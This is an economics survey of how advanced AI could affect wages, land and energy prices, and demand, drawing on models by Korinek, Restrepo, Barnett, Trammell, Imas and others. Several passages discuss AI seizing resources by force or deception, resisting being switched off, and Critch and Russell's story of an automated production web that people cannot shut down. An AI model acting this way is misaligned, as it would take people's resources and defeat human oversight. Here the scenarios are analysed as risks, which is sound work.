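*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. Walking on two legs over rough ground takes far more than adding up a spreadsheet. In the paper's model, machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computation, and that amount rises exponentially.

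Wages depend on whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. If they do, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If there is no maximum, some work always remains for people. Wages may then rise forever if enough tasks are very difficult, but they eventually collapse if such tasks are too rare. Korinek and Suh note that the brain's computing capacity is finite, which is a reason to expect a maximum.

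Wages can also fall well before machines can do everything. The following figures use their set-up with one unit of labour, nine units of capital and an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. A unit of labour and a unit of capital are equally productive at any task that both can do.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.24 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.31 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.24 |
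| 90% | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| All | 10.0 | 1.00 |

At first automation helps workers, because they concentrate on fewer tasks while machines supply plenty of everything else. Once about 70 per cent of tasks are automated, there are too many people for the work that is left. At 90 per cent, some people start doing tasks that machines also do, so another worker is worth exactly as much as another machine. The wage has by then dropped by more than three quarters from its peak, even though a tenth of all tasks still need a human.

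More capital would have prevented the fall. If the economy had 81 units of capital by the time machines could do 90 per cent of tasks, the wage would be 25. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. In one of their simulations, AI automates many cognitive jobs in a burst and leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse, then recover once investment catches up. In two others, machines can do every task after 5 or 20 years, and wages collapse without recovering. Slowing automation could raise wages considerably in those cases, but the economy would give up a growing share of output.

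### Restrepo: paid, but not missed

Human wages need not fall to zero even when AI can do every task, as the bottom row of the table shows. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what would then set the wage. Restrepo teaches at Yale and sits on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic. He assumes that a finite amount of compute (computing capacity) can replicate every kind of human work, including physical work, since computers can control machines. He also assumes that compute keeps growing without limit.

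Restrepo sorts work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work whose supply must grow for output to grow indefinitely. Otherwise, its price would rise without limit. His examples include energy, logistics, science and national defence. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests hospitality, crafts, court work and perhaps academic economics as examples.

Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. Suppose only people ran power stations. As the rest of the economy grew, operators' wages would rise until using compute to do their job became cheaper than hiring a person, and companies would then add automated operators. People could keep working alongside them. Some supplementary work might never be automated, because its price never gets high enough to justify the compute.

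This is consistent with comparative advantage, because Ricardo's theory doesn't require both sides to specialise when one is far bigger. In the earlier repair example, AI units did both designs and repairs when there were too few people to do all the repairs. In Restrepo's model, the same eventually happens in every kind of bottleneck work.

Once compute is doing some of every bottleneck task, a worker's contribution is the compute she saves. If replicating her work takes 50 units of compute and she turns up, those 50 units can do something else. Leaving supplementary work aside, total output becomes

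output = A × (total compute + compute needed to replicate all human work),

where A is what one more unit of compute adds to output. People and compute used to multiply each other's productivity, and now their contributions simply add up. Twice as much compute no longer makes a worker more valuable. Her wage is the price of compute multiplied by the amount needed to replicate her most compute-hungry skill. Someone in supplementary work that machines leave alone earns less than that, because otherwise automating her would pay.

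Researchers estimate that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. Suppose replicating a worker takes about that much compute, and that renting 10¹⁵ operations a second costs $2 an hour. At the low estimate, her work is worth $20 an hour, or $40,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. At the high estimate, it is worth $2,000 an hour, or $4 million a year. If the price of compute then fell to a tenth, or better software needed only a tenth as much compute, the low figure would fall to $4,000 a year. That is half the $8,000 that food, shelter and energy cost in the earlier year of the million-worker example. She would be no worse off if those necessities became cheaper at the same rate, but the prices of land and energy may not fall as fast as the price of chips.

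The labour share goes to zero because compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second. Eight billion brains would add less than one part in 10²⁶ to that, even at the high estimate of a brain's computing capacity. However, the labour share may take a long time to get close to zero. Restrepo puts current computing capacity at 10²¹ operations a second, based on a 2023 estimate, which equals somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000 brains.

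Wages can keep rising even as their share of output disappears. In an extension of the model, AI also does the research, and the resulting technology makes both compute and people more productive. If compute grows by 20 per cent a year and the parameter for how quickly discoveries get harder is set to 2, technology and wages grow by 10 per cent a year and output grows by 30 per cent. A worker's pay would then double about every seven years.

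Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't earn less than they would with no AI at all. If a representative 1 per cent of them moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, their output would be worth 1 per cent of the old economy's total wages. The AI economy would lose output equal to their current wages, since competition pays people what they add to output. If current wages were lower than the old ones, the move would raise total output. But in a competitive economy any such move would already have happened, so total wages can't be lower than before.

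The guarantee covers only the total, so some workers can lose badly while others gain. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, whereas people in the zone would need land and energy that AI producers are also bidding for. Finally, its baseline is an economy without compute. In the Korinek and Suh example, the wage reached 4.31 and then fell to 1, the same as with no machines. That satisfies Restrepo's result, but the fall would still feel catastrophic to anyone who had taken on a mortgage at the peak wage.

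How suddenly wages fall depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, companies automate a task only when wages have risen to the cost of replacing people, so pay adjusts gradually. If compute is plentiful but the algorithms are missing, people who do the last unautomated tasks earn a large premium, which they lose as soon as software can do those tasks.

### Would any essential task stay human?

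Under these models, an AI economy needs people only if there is an essential task that machines can't do. The definition of superintelligence doesn't rule out such a task, because it only requires AI to outperform people at nearly all useful work. In a weak-link model, one such task could be enough to make people indispensable.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) proposes physical work as the exception. Moravec's paradox is that some things people find easy, such as moving around a cluttered room, are very hard for machines. According to the paper, human work can persist in two situations. In the first, compute stops growing at some limit, so a task that needs a lot of it is never worth automating. In the second, compute grows forever, but at least one essential physical task can't be automated with any finite amount of it.

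It is hard to believe that any task people do is beyond every finite amount of compute, because people do it with a finite brain and body. A superintelligence might need decades to match human hands, or might find it cheaper to redesign the work so that it doesn't require hands. It is more plausible that compute is limited, but then people keep the work because they cost less than the machine, so their pay still can't rise above what the machine costs.

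Whether a task holds back growth also depends on who needs it done. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to go on doing for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or running a kindergarten class. These tasks could hold back an economy that produces for people, but not an AI sector that makes chips and power stations for its own use. The difference doesn't appear in the growth models because they combine all output into one total. Restrepo's list of bottlenecks includes feeding and sheltering people, which is a bottleneck only if whoever directs production wants people fed and sheltered. He accepts that the boundary between bottlenecks and other work will depend partly on future preferences.

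People could also choose to reserve some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as priest and judge "nostalgic" if society keeps them for people after machines could do them. With enough such jobs, wages can keep growing even when full automation is technically possible. The number of these jobs would depend partly on how much customers prefer human service, and also on whether people can enforce the rules that reserve them. This tie is therefore one of those that need working property rights and laws.

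In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make the most ambitious case that checking AI's work will remain a human bottleneck. The cost of having AI do a task falls exponentially, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. They think this explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code found customers early, since a person can judge the output in seconds. Verifying a plan that unfolds over years is much harder. As AI takes on longer tasks, they argue, the supply of people who can check and take responsibility for the work limits how much of it has real value.

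Catalini and colleagues also explain why this bottleneck might not protect anyone. Companies that automate junior jobs stop training the experts who would do the checking later. Experts who record how they judge good work supply the training data for their own replacements. An AI system used to check another may share its blind spots. A company can also often profit by skipping the check. Suppose an expert charges $200 to review a piece of AI work, and an unreviewed piece causes $350 of damage on average, of which $50 falls on the company and $300 on other people. The company saves $150 by not hiring the expert, although the review would have been worth paying for overall.

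If many companies do this, Catalini and colleagues expect a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output grows explosively while less and less of it matches what people intended. Output in that economy grows without human checking, so checking is not a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense. It limits only how much the output benefits people. Superintelligence would make checking even harder, since reviewers may be unable to follow work far beyond the best humans' abilities. Liability laws could still force companies to wait for human approval, and AI output would then depend on people as long as those laws remained in force.

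## Models of scarce resources: competition for land, energy and materials

In the growth models, machines can multiply without running out of any input, but growth may also need something in fixed supply, such as land. *The economics of transformative AI* attributes today's living standards in advanced countries, about twenty times higher than before the Industrial Revolution, partly to a shortage of workers that raised wages. AI and robots would end that shortage. Land or energy, both of which people need to survive, could then become the scarce input.

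### Korinek's island of people and machines

*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) models machines as economists usually model people, as agents who consume, rather than as objects that people invest in. Both use up resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and both supply work. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek told the Darden School of Business. Each population grows when its members get more than their upkeep requires and shrinks when they get less, whether or not the machines are conscious.

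The simplest version makes people and machines perfect substitutes and adds one fixed resource:

output = T^α × (work by people + work by machines)^(1 − α),

where T is the amount of land and α is the share of output that landowners receive.

Korinek's slides present this only in symbols, so this example uses numbers for an invented island where α is ½. The island's yearly output, in sacks of grain, is the square root of the product of 30,000 and the number of workers. A person needs 10 sacks a year, while a machine that does the same work needs energy and parts worth 2.5 sacks a year. The table shows where the two populations settle.

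| Who owns the land | People | Machines | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, before machines exist | 300 | 0 | 3,000 | 5 |
| People | 400 | 800 | 6,000 | 2.5 |
| People own five ninths, machines the rest | 300 | 2,400 | 9,000 | 1.67 |
| Machines | 0 | 4,800 | 12,000 | 1.25 |

The last three rows lie on what Korinek calls the Malthusian frontier, the combinations of human and machine populations that the same land can support if nothing is wasted. He named it after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until resources run short.

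In the second row, machines support people. The island feeds 100 more people than it could before, although the wage has halved and now covers only a quarter of a person's upkeep. Land rent covers the other 7.5 sacks. Korinek suggests picturing either that people own everything, including the machines, or that the machines are "emancipated but broke", earning exactly what they need to keep running.

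Less efficient machines would crowd people out from the start. When the island has no machines, one more worker adds 5 sacks, so a machine that needs 8 sacks would leave 3 fewer for the people. With α at ½, a machine must produce at least twice as much as a person per sack of upkeep for the island to feed more people with it.

Efficient machines also crowd people out once there are enough machines. The 801st machine adds slightly less than the 2.5 sacks it uses, so people who own the land have no reason to keep that machine. But machines that own land can spend the rent on more machines. By the time machines own four ninths of the land, the human population is back to 300, and when they own all of it, no people are left. Output is then twice what it was when people owned the land. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek 2018), a set of slides for a later talk, concludes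 that "an economy of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible."

Machines could gain land legally if they started with some wealth and were more productive or more patient than people. They could also gain it outside the law, by outwitting people or by force. Korinek gives the computer virus as an example of taking resources without buying them.

The assumption that people multiply until they can barely survive doesn't fit rich countries today. If the islanders owned the land and stayed at 300, they could use 900 machines and have 12.5 sacks each instead of 10. But having fewer children wouldn't protect them if machines owned the land, because the machines would keep multiplying until the wage reached 1.25 sacks.

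### Three ways out

Korinek then lets machines improve for ever. Human wages and numbers fall towards zero, he finds, unless at least one of three conditions holds.

- People keep all the fixed resources, and AI systems have no property rights.
- AI has no use for any of the fixed resources that go into goods for people.
- AI needs some good that only human labour can help to produce.

Work that only people need done, such as running a kindergarten, doesn't meet the last condition.

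The condition about unwanted resources might hold for a while, since people don't need silicon for food. But it may not last, according to Pueyo (2018) in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*. He argues that sufficiently advanced technology would let producers get round most material shortages by using more energy, for instance to recover minerals that earlier use has scattered. Energy would then be the limit underlying all the others, and people need it too. Material shortages could also help people, however. Human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, whereas most machines today depend on minerals that are running out, so Pueyo thinks people might stay cheaper than machines for work that doesn't require much strength or intelligence.

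### Korinek and Stiglitz on a Malthusian race

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, describe how the competition might unfold. They assume that people can't or don't assert ownership over superintelligent AI. Human biology changes slowly, so raising a person takes about as much food and housing as it used to. The cost of making another AI falls quickly, because a dollar buys roughly twice as much computing power every two years.

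At first, people benefit. The AI population barely raises prices, most of the materials it wants are of little interest to people, and its work makes everything cheaper. As it grows, it bids up land and energy until many people can't afford them. The human population can shrink without anyone starving if more and more couples decide they can't afford the space and schooling that children need.

People start out owning the land, and Korinek and Stiglitz expect them to be tempted to sell it to AIs. Suppose a plot brings in $10,000 a year forever. Someone who discounts future income by 5 per cent a year values the plot at $200,000, while an AI that discounts it by 2 per cent values it at $500,000. Both gain if the AI buys the plot for $300,000, but if the seller spends the money, her children will be tenants. An AI may also offer more because it can earn more from the land.

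Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest that it may be necessary to limit people's right to sell their land, which would create a kind of human "reservation". Energy is harder to reserve than land because it is used up. People would need a permanent right to a certain amount each year, or an income that rises with its price. Limits on land sales would also restrict the owners they are meant to protect, and would do nothing for people who own no land when the limits begin.

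A tax could help those people. The island model treats people as one owner, but suppose 40 of the 400 islanders held all the land. The other 360 would each have only their wage of 2.5 sacks. If the government taxed away the full rent of 3,000 sacks and shared it equally, everyone would have 10. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that such a tax wouldn't reduce output, because landowners can't respond by producing less land.

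All of this depends on AI respecting property rights. Korinek and Stiglitz think that people might be able to enforce those rights against an AI of roughly human intelligence, for example by threatening to switch it off. They compare people facing a far more intelligent AI to a two-year-old trying to assert property rights against adults.

### Barnett's case for wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett makes the best-known version of the argument about wages in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He guesses there is about a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125.

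Barnett starts with a production function in which output depends on technology, labour, capital and land. AGI that can do any job counts as extra labour. Suppose labour receives 60 per cent of output, capital 30 per cent and land 10 per cent. If AGI multiplied the workforce by 1,000 and nothing else changed, the wage would fall by 94 per cent. He thinks something like this could happen for a time, because computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge job.

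AGI could also help to build railways and other capital. If capital grew 1,000-fold along with the workforce, output would rise about 500-fold and the wage would fall by only half. That fall would be due entirely to land, because each worker would have a thousandth as much of it. If landowners received half of output, as on Korinek's island, the wage would fall by 97 per cent.

Barnett accepts that better technology could easily make up for a halving of wages, and he expects innovation to support wages for many years after AGI arrives. But he argues that it can't do so for ever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, each additional AGI lowers the wage again. In the past, wages couldn't stay below subsistence because famine reduced the number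 of workers. With AGI, the lower limit is the cost of running a machine, which could be much less than the cost of feeding a person.

The 30,000-year calculation shows that growth must slow eventually, but not that it will do so by 2125. Barnett's odds are personal guesses that also allow for laws protecting human jobs, customers who prefer people and distrust of AI managers. They concern wages rather than welfare. He remains broadly optimistic because people may live on investments, government support or charity, though he doesn't rule out their losing their wealth through seizure or revolution.

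### Would land matter that much?

The economist Philip Trammell sets out when Barnett's result holds in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. Under constant returns to scale, doubling all labour and capital doubles output. Adding robots then has almost no effect on wages, just as adding people would if there were enough tools for everyone. When a fixed resource causes decreasing returns, each additional person or robot leaves less for the others to work with. The table gives the effect on wages once machines can produce everything and capital is abundant.

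| Returns to scale | Machines replace people imperfectly | Machines replace people perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Could go either way | Fall |
| Constant | Rise | Could go either way |
| Increasing | Rise | Rise |

People often ask why anyone would hire them if a robot could do their job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Trammell replies that a kilowatt-hour would then be very valuable, because it could power a robot doing a person's job. Under constant returns, the owners of power stations would earn more without the worker earning less. This is a good answer if wages are measured in goods in general, but a weaker one if they are measured in energy, because the worker's heating would cost more.

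Barnett replied that Trammell's conditions for falling wages are almost exactly his own, so they disagree mainly about how strongly fixed resources affect wages. Trammell thinks the effect is weak for now because spending on natural resources is only a small part of output. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he puts mining at 1.2 per cent of US GDP. That figure leaves out the rent of land under farms and homes, and the share spent on natural resources could grow. Korinek and Stiglitz note that land's share keeps rising if the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else is below 1, just as the hairdressers' share rose when shirts became cheap.

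A small fall in wages can accompany a large fall in what people can afford. When AGI multiplied labour and capital by 1,000 in the example above, the wage halved but the rent of a hectare rose 500-fold, so an hour's pay would rent only a thousandth as much land as before. Doubling the efficiency of all production would restore the wage but also double the rent, so an hour's pay would still rent no more land. To protect people who live on wages, technology would have to reduce the land or energy needed for food and housing.

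Pueyo raises the same problem with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's expectation that even a minute share of an astronomical GDP would make everyone rich. Pueyo argues that if most of the growth is in virtual goods while food still depends on scarce resources with other uses, a minute share of income might buy only a minute amount of food. He cites the role of biofuels in recent famines, when fuel crops competed with food crops.

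AI might also find new resources. Korinek and Stiglitz accept that it could remove one limit after another, and that far more energy is available beyond Earth. Pueyo doubts that this would relieve people on Earth for long, because even energy from fusion or from space ends up as waste heat that warms the planet.

New resources would benefit owners more than workers. If Korinek's island doubled in size while its people owned it, output and rent would eventually double, but the machines would multiply until the wage fell back to 2.5 sacks. Wages would stay higher only while discoveries of new resources kept ahead of the growth in the number of machines.

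### When people can't afford tools

Wages can collapse even without a fixed resource if AI uses capital more productively than people do. *Wages under superintelligence* argues that a superintelligence that gets more output than people from each unit of capital at every task would outbid them for all of it. People would then earn only what they can produce without capital, however fast the capital stock grows.

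Suppose a set of workshop tools costs $10,000 and lets a carpenter earn an extra $1,500 a year. If investors can earn 5 per cent elsewhere, she can rent the tools for about $500 a year, ignoring wear, and keep the other $1,000. If AI producers can earn 40 per cent on anything they buy, the rent rises to $4,000 and she is better off without the tools. Making a million more sets won't help her as long as AI producers can earn 40 per cent on each one.

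Trammell reaches a similar result in a model with two sectors, one that uses only capital and one in which people work with tools. If capital and labour have equal weight in the second sector, and capital becomes ten times as productive in the first, investors move money to the first until each worker has a hundredth of her previous tools and earns a tenth of her previous wage. He adds that wages can still rise if tools for human workers improve as fast as machines that work alone.

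*Wages under superintelligence* accepts that its argument fails in some situations, and its assumptions suggest which ones. If there were even one task at which people got more from a tool than AI did, they could outbid AI for that tool. The carpenter could also keep working if she owned her tools, although she would earn more by renting them out. The argument also requires returns on capital to stay high. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, sets out the standard view that each additional machine adds less than the one before, so returns fall as capital becomes abundant. If they fell from 40 to 10 per cent, the tools would rent for $1,000 and the carpenter could afford them again. But cheaper capital doesn't make land cheaper, so she might still be unable to afford space for them.

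The essay itself concludes that workers would need redistribution or other political reforms to avoid a horrible outcome.

### Could people just produce for one another?

If AI has no use for human work, people could still bake, build and cut hair for each other, as they did before AI existed. Forethought makes a similar point with Italians, who earn higher wages than they would if they were the only people in the world. By the same reasoning, people should earn at least as much alongside robots as they would alone, although Trammell also thinks wages could fall to zero. The comparison assumes that Italians keep Italy's land and resources, and Restrepo's guarantee about total wages needs a similar assumption.

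A human economy would also have trouble staying separate. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, describes people who sell services to one another but also want goods from the automated economy. Money leaves the human economy whenever they buy such goods, and the automated economy has no demand for services such as a human barista's. If people spend 30 per cent of their income on machine-made goods and sell nothing in return, less than 3 per cent of their money is still circulating among them after ten rounds of spending. They could cover the loss with income from property, or stop it by doing without machine-made goods, but then they would need land to produce their own food.

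Suppose 50 people on a farm grow 1,000 sacks of food a year. They need 600 to live on, including what they trade for clothes and tools. The land would rent for 300 sacks a year. Then a data-centre operator offers the equivalent of 3,000 sacks a year for it, three times what the farm can grow. Food is still on sale because other farmers grow it on land that data centres can't use.

| What the 50 people have each year | Rent of 300 sacks | Rent of 3,000 sacks |
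|---|---|---|
| They own the land and farm it | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| They own the land and let it | 300 | 3,000 |
| They rent the land and farm it | 700 | −2,000 |

If the farmers own the land, they can refuse the offer and eat as well as before, or accept it and have three times as much food without working. If they rent the land, they have to leave, even though the soil is as fertile as ever and they work just as hard. Any rent above 400 sacks would have forced them out, because the rest of the harvest would not have fed them. They would then depend on wages, and an employer who can use machines may not pay them the 12 sacks a year that each of them needs.

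Owning the land doesn't guarantee that they can go on farming. If the government taxes land at 1 per cent of its value each year, and land sells for 20 times its annual rent, their tax bill rises from 60 sacks to 600. That leaves them 400 sacks, too little to live on. They would have to rent out the land, which would bring in 2,400 sacks after tax. They would then be well off, but no longer a separate economy. Farmers who buy diesel and fertiliser would have a similar problem if AI bid up the price of energy. A community that wanted to live apart would need its own land and energy supply, and probably a tax exemption.

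The farmers' position also depends on somebody enforcing their property rights. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) uses a "jungle economy" model, in which a stronger party can take everything a weaker one has. If an AI is stronger than every human, the only equilibrium is that it takes all the resources, so farmers who own their land are no safer than tenants. People keep something only if the AI wants less than there is.

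The AI in this model only has to be stronger than each person separately. The model leaves out police forces and armies, which combine the strength of many people, so it doesn't show that an AI could defeat them. But a higher rent makes it more important to enforce the farmers' title to the land. If the rent rises from 300 sacks a year to 3,000, the title is worth ten times as much to the farmers, but the operator also saves ten times as much by seizing the land instead of paying.

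## Demand and prices: whether an economy needs human buyers

A tenant who loses his farm to a data centre also has less to spend in the shops. If automation did this to most people, companies would have more to sell and fewer customers able to pay. Many writers have concluded that automation must therefore be self-defeating. Citrini's warning about ghost GDP is a recent example, but Martin Ford had already argued in *The Lights in the Tunnel* that a mass-market economy must decline under full automation, because the people who live on wages also buy the products.

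### The island that runs out of customers

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas tests the argument with an imagined island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts, using nets and ladders that belong to 10 owners. The workers spend everything they earn on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats 10 of each a day and wants no more. Self-operating nets then replace the fishermen, who move to the coconut groves and may end up better off because fish are cheaper. Then somebody invents a coconut harvester, and there is no work left. The workers now earn and spend nothing, so the island sells only the 200 items a day that the owners want, although its machines could produce 10,000.

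Imas then builds a model in which companies produce only what people buy. Everyone spends a basic amount, and on top of that workers spend 90 cents of each dollar of income and owners spend 20 cents. While workers receive 60 per cent of all income, average spending from each dollar is 62 cents. With basic spending of 38, output is 38/(1 − 0.62), or 100. AI then cuts the workers' share to 5 per cent and prices by 30 per cent. Basic spending rises only to 40, because people already have most of what they want, and average spending from each dollar drops to 23.5 cents. Output falls to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52.

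The result depends heavily on how people respond to cheap goods. If basic spending rose to 60, output would shrink only once the workers' share fell below 29 per cent. If basic spending rose above 80, output would grow even if workers earned nothing.

The outcome also depends on what happens to savings. Owners save 80 cents of each dollar, and in this version of the model nobody spends or invests that money. Normally a company would borrow it to build something, and an order for machines keeps people or factories busy just as an order for coconuts does. Imas therefore adds investment, which starts at 15 per cent of output. After the workers' share collapses, investment would have to rise above 50 per cent of output to keep output at 100. If interest rates can't fall far enough to make that much investment worthwhile, output drops to about 37.

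Imas doesn't expect AI to shrink the economy. He thinks rich people would find new things to want, governments would step in, and labour's share would probably fall less far. But he thinks weak demand could slow growth.

He also discusses *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which the economy shrinks because people save too little. Young people save out of their wages, and those savings pay for all the machinery. As software lasts longer, companies need fewer programmers, so wages and savings fall. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 per cent and then falls to 4.2 per cent below its starting point, while the stock of physical capital shrinks by 65 per cent. With a higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. The decline therefore happens only if wages fund investment and nobody else replaces the lost savings. Owners who save 80 cents of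 every dollar, like those in Imas's model, would easily replace them.

### More productive machines, less output

Barkan (2024), in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, describes a third way output could fall. In the model, one firm is the only seller of goods and the only employer. It has 50 units of capital, and nobody can build more. At first it needs workers to use the capital. With Barkan's figures, it makes about 96 units of product, pays 44 of them in wages and keeps 52. Then a new technology lets each unit of capital make 1.2 units without a worker. The firm dismisses everyone and makes only 60 units, but it keeps them all. At its lowest point, output is about 40 per cent below where it began.

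With these figures, competing firms would also dismiss everyone, although Barkan presents the lack of competition as the model's distinctive feature. Once capital can earn 1.2 by itself, no employer can afford to pay a worker more than about 1.89, and nobody in the model works for less than 2. The fixed stock of capital matters more than the lack of competition, because another 30 units would bring output back to 96, as would better machines. Barkan accepts that output recovers if the technology keeps improving, but warns that people could starve in the meantime or that a financial crisis could stop the improvement.

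### Von Neumann's economy without consumers

The self-defeating argument is strongest where investors have nothing profitable left to build. The mathematician John von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, first presented at Princeton in 1932, described an economy where that never happens. Producers use goods to make other goods, which may in turn be used to make the first. Workers consume only what they need to work, so their food is an input, like fuel for a tractor, and all other income goes back into production. Peskin (2019), in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium*, remarks that the model does not distinguish between producers and consumers.

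A small example needs only two processes:

- A factory turns 1 machine and 1 unit of energy into 2 machines.
- A power station turns 1 machine into 1 machine and 1.5 units of energy. In other words, the machine survives and produces energy.

Suppose the economy has 200 machines and 100 units of energy. The factories use 100 machines and all the energy, and end the period with 200 machines. The power stations use the other 100 machines, and end the period with those 100 machines plus 150 units of energy. The economy now has 300 machines and 150 units of energy, 50 per cent more of each, and both can grow by 50 per cent again next period.

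Both businesses make money. If a machine costs as much as 3 units of energy, a factory starts with goods worth 4 and ends with goods worth 6. A power station starts with a machine worth 3 and ends with goods worth 4.5. Each earns a 50 per cent return, the same as the growth rate, and von Neumann proved that the two rates always match in his model. The factories and power stations are each other's customers, so neither needs human buyers to stay in business.

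Human consumption slows this economy down. The table shows what happens if people take the same share of the machines and energy at the end of every period and use them outside production.

| Share of output people take | Growth per period | Machines after ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 11,533 |
| 10% | 35% | 4,021 |
| 20% | 20% | 1,238 |
| One third | 0% | 200 |
| 40% | −10% | 70 |

If people wanted only energy, producers could put more of their machines into power stations. People could then take half the energy, and the economy would still grow by about 36 per cent a period.

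A real AI economy would need thousands of goods rather than two, and it would still depend on people if only they could make even one necessary part. Von Neumann also assumed that natural resources could expand without limit. On Korinek's island, where land is fixed, machines stop multiplying once the next one would produce less than its upkeep requires. Both are serious limits on production, but neither comes from a lack of customers.

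### Companies that serve only each other

In *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander imagines how such an economy might develop from the present one. A company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys the car to take her child to football. Software and robots replace the inventor, workers and chief executive, raising profits each time. Then an automated fund buys the company, and it starts making batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. The company is still profitable, but it no longer makes anything that a person wants.

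Alexander's simplest loop has two companies. One makes mining robots from steel, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts payment in money or in the other's product, so they could keep trading and expanding even if no one else wanted steel or robots.

He doubts this would happen. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on, so every chain of customers ought to end with a person. People also provided the original investment, which should make them the final owners. On this view, a closed loop could form only by accident, perhaps through an accumulation of small errors. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and a human customer, and each slightly misjudges what the next one wants, the mine's output could end up far from what the customer wanted. If each link kept 99 per cent of the original purpose, about 37 per cent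 would remain after a hundred links.

Alexander's history explains why people found companies, but a company can outlast the purpose it was founded for. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) describe how this could happen without an accident. In their fictional "production web", competing companies automate management first, then nearly everything else. Automated companies close deals faster, so they prefer to deal with one another, and companies that keep human staff fall behind. Eventually mining, construction, power, freight and robot-manufacturing companies can supply each other with everything they need.

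For a long time people are better off, because the web also sells them cheap goods. But the companies' software has learned its goals by imitating human business leaders, and pursues some mixture of profit, size, market share and status. Once the companies no longer need people's goodwill, less and less of what they do benefits people, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen begin to run out. By then people rely on the web for basic needs and can't easily shut it down. Critch and Russell offer this as a story rather than a forecast. Its weakest step is probably the failure of regulation, since governments would have years of visible automation in which to act. But they would have to act against companies that were making most voters richer.

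### Would investors keep paying?

Human investors seem likely to object before production becomes pointless. A share is valuable because its owner can eventually spend what it pays out. If a company will only ever build machines for other companies that build machines, its shareholders get nothing, and the share price should collapse once they realise this.

This would stop a company that still needed to raise money. But in the two-process economy, factories and power stations expand using their own output, so shareholders could stop them only if their votes counted and they used them. They may not want to, because an owner who leaves a machine in production for one more period can take out one and a half machines instead of one, and the same is true in the next period. Some owners may also want power or a fleet of spacecraft more than consumer goods, and would pay for production that looks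 pointless to everyone else. If AI systems owned property, they could do the investing themselves. Sharma has a model in which machines are also the consumers.

In Critch and Russell's story, the companies still have boards of directors, but even the worried members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them quiet. So the investor objection holds only if human owners keep their shares, understand what the companies are doing and can still overrule them.

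### What prices transmit

Short of the extreme case of a closed loop, people could remain customers whose wants hardly affect what anyone produces. A price reflects how much money buyers will give up for something, which depends on both how much they want it and how much money they have. A family willing to spend its last $50 on heating would be outbid by a data centre operator that can easily spend $60 for the same energy.

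The table shows a town's electricity market. People spend $90,000 on electricity in every column, which is 90 per cent of total spending in the first. In the other two, AI producers spend so much that the human share is 1 per cent.

| | People 90% of demand | People 1%, same supply | People 1%, supply 90 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending by people | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Spending by AI producers | $10,000 | $8,910,000 | $8,910,000 |
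| Electricity (megawatt-hours) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 90,000 |
| Price per megawatt-hour | $100 | $9,000 | $100 |
| Electricity people get | 900 | 10 | 900 |

In the middle column, people pay as much as before and get about a ninetieth of the electricity. In the last column, new power stations have brought the price back down, and people get as much electricity as they used to. So AI demand doesn't have to hurt people if supply keeps up.

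Even in the last column, people have lost most of their influence over the market. Suppose a cold winter makes them willing to spend 20 per cent more on power. If supply stays the same, that now raises the price by 0.2 per cent. When people were 90 per cent of demand, it would have raised the price by 18 per cent, giving power companies a strong reason to produce more.

Their influence over investment shrinks in the same way. Suppose the power company can afford one improvement. Preventing evening blackouts would make electricity worth 10 per cent more to households, while steadier voltage would make it worth 1 per cent more to AI producers. For every $100 of sales in the first column, preventing blackouts adds $9 of value and steadier voltage adds 10 cents. When households are 1 per cent of demand, preventing blackouts adds 10 cents and steadier voltage adds 99 cents. A company that responds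 to its customers' demand, as textbooks say it should, would then choose steadier voltage and leave households with blackouts.

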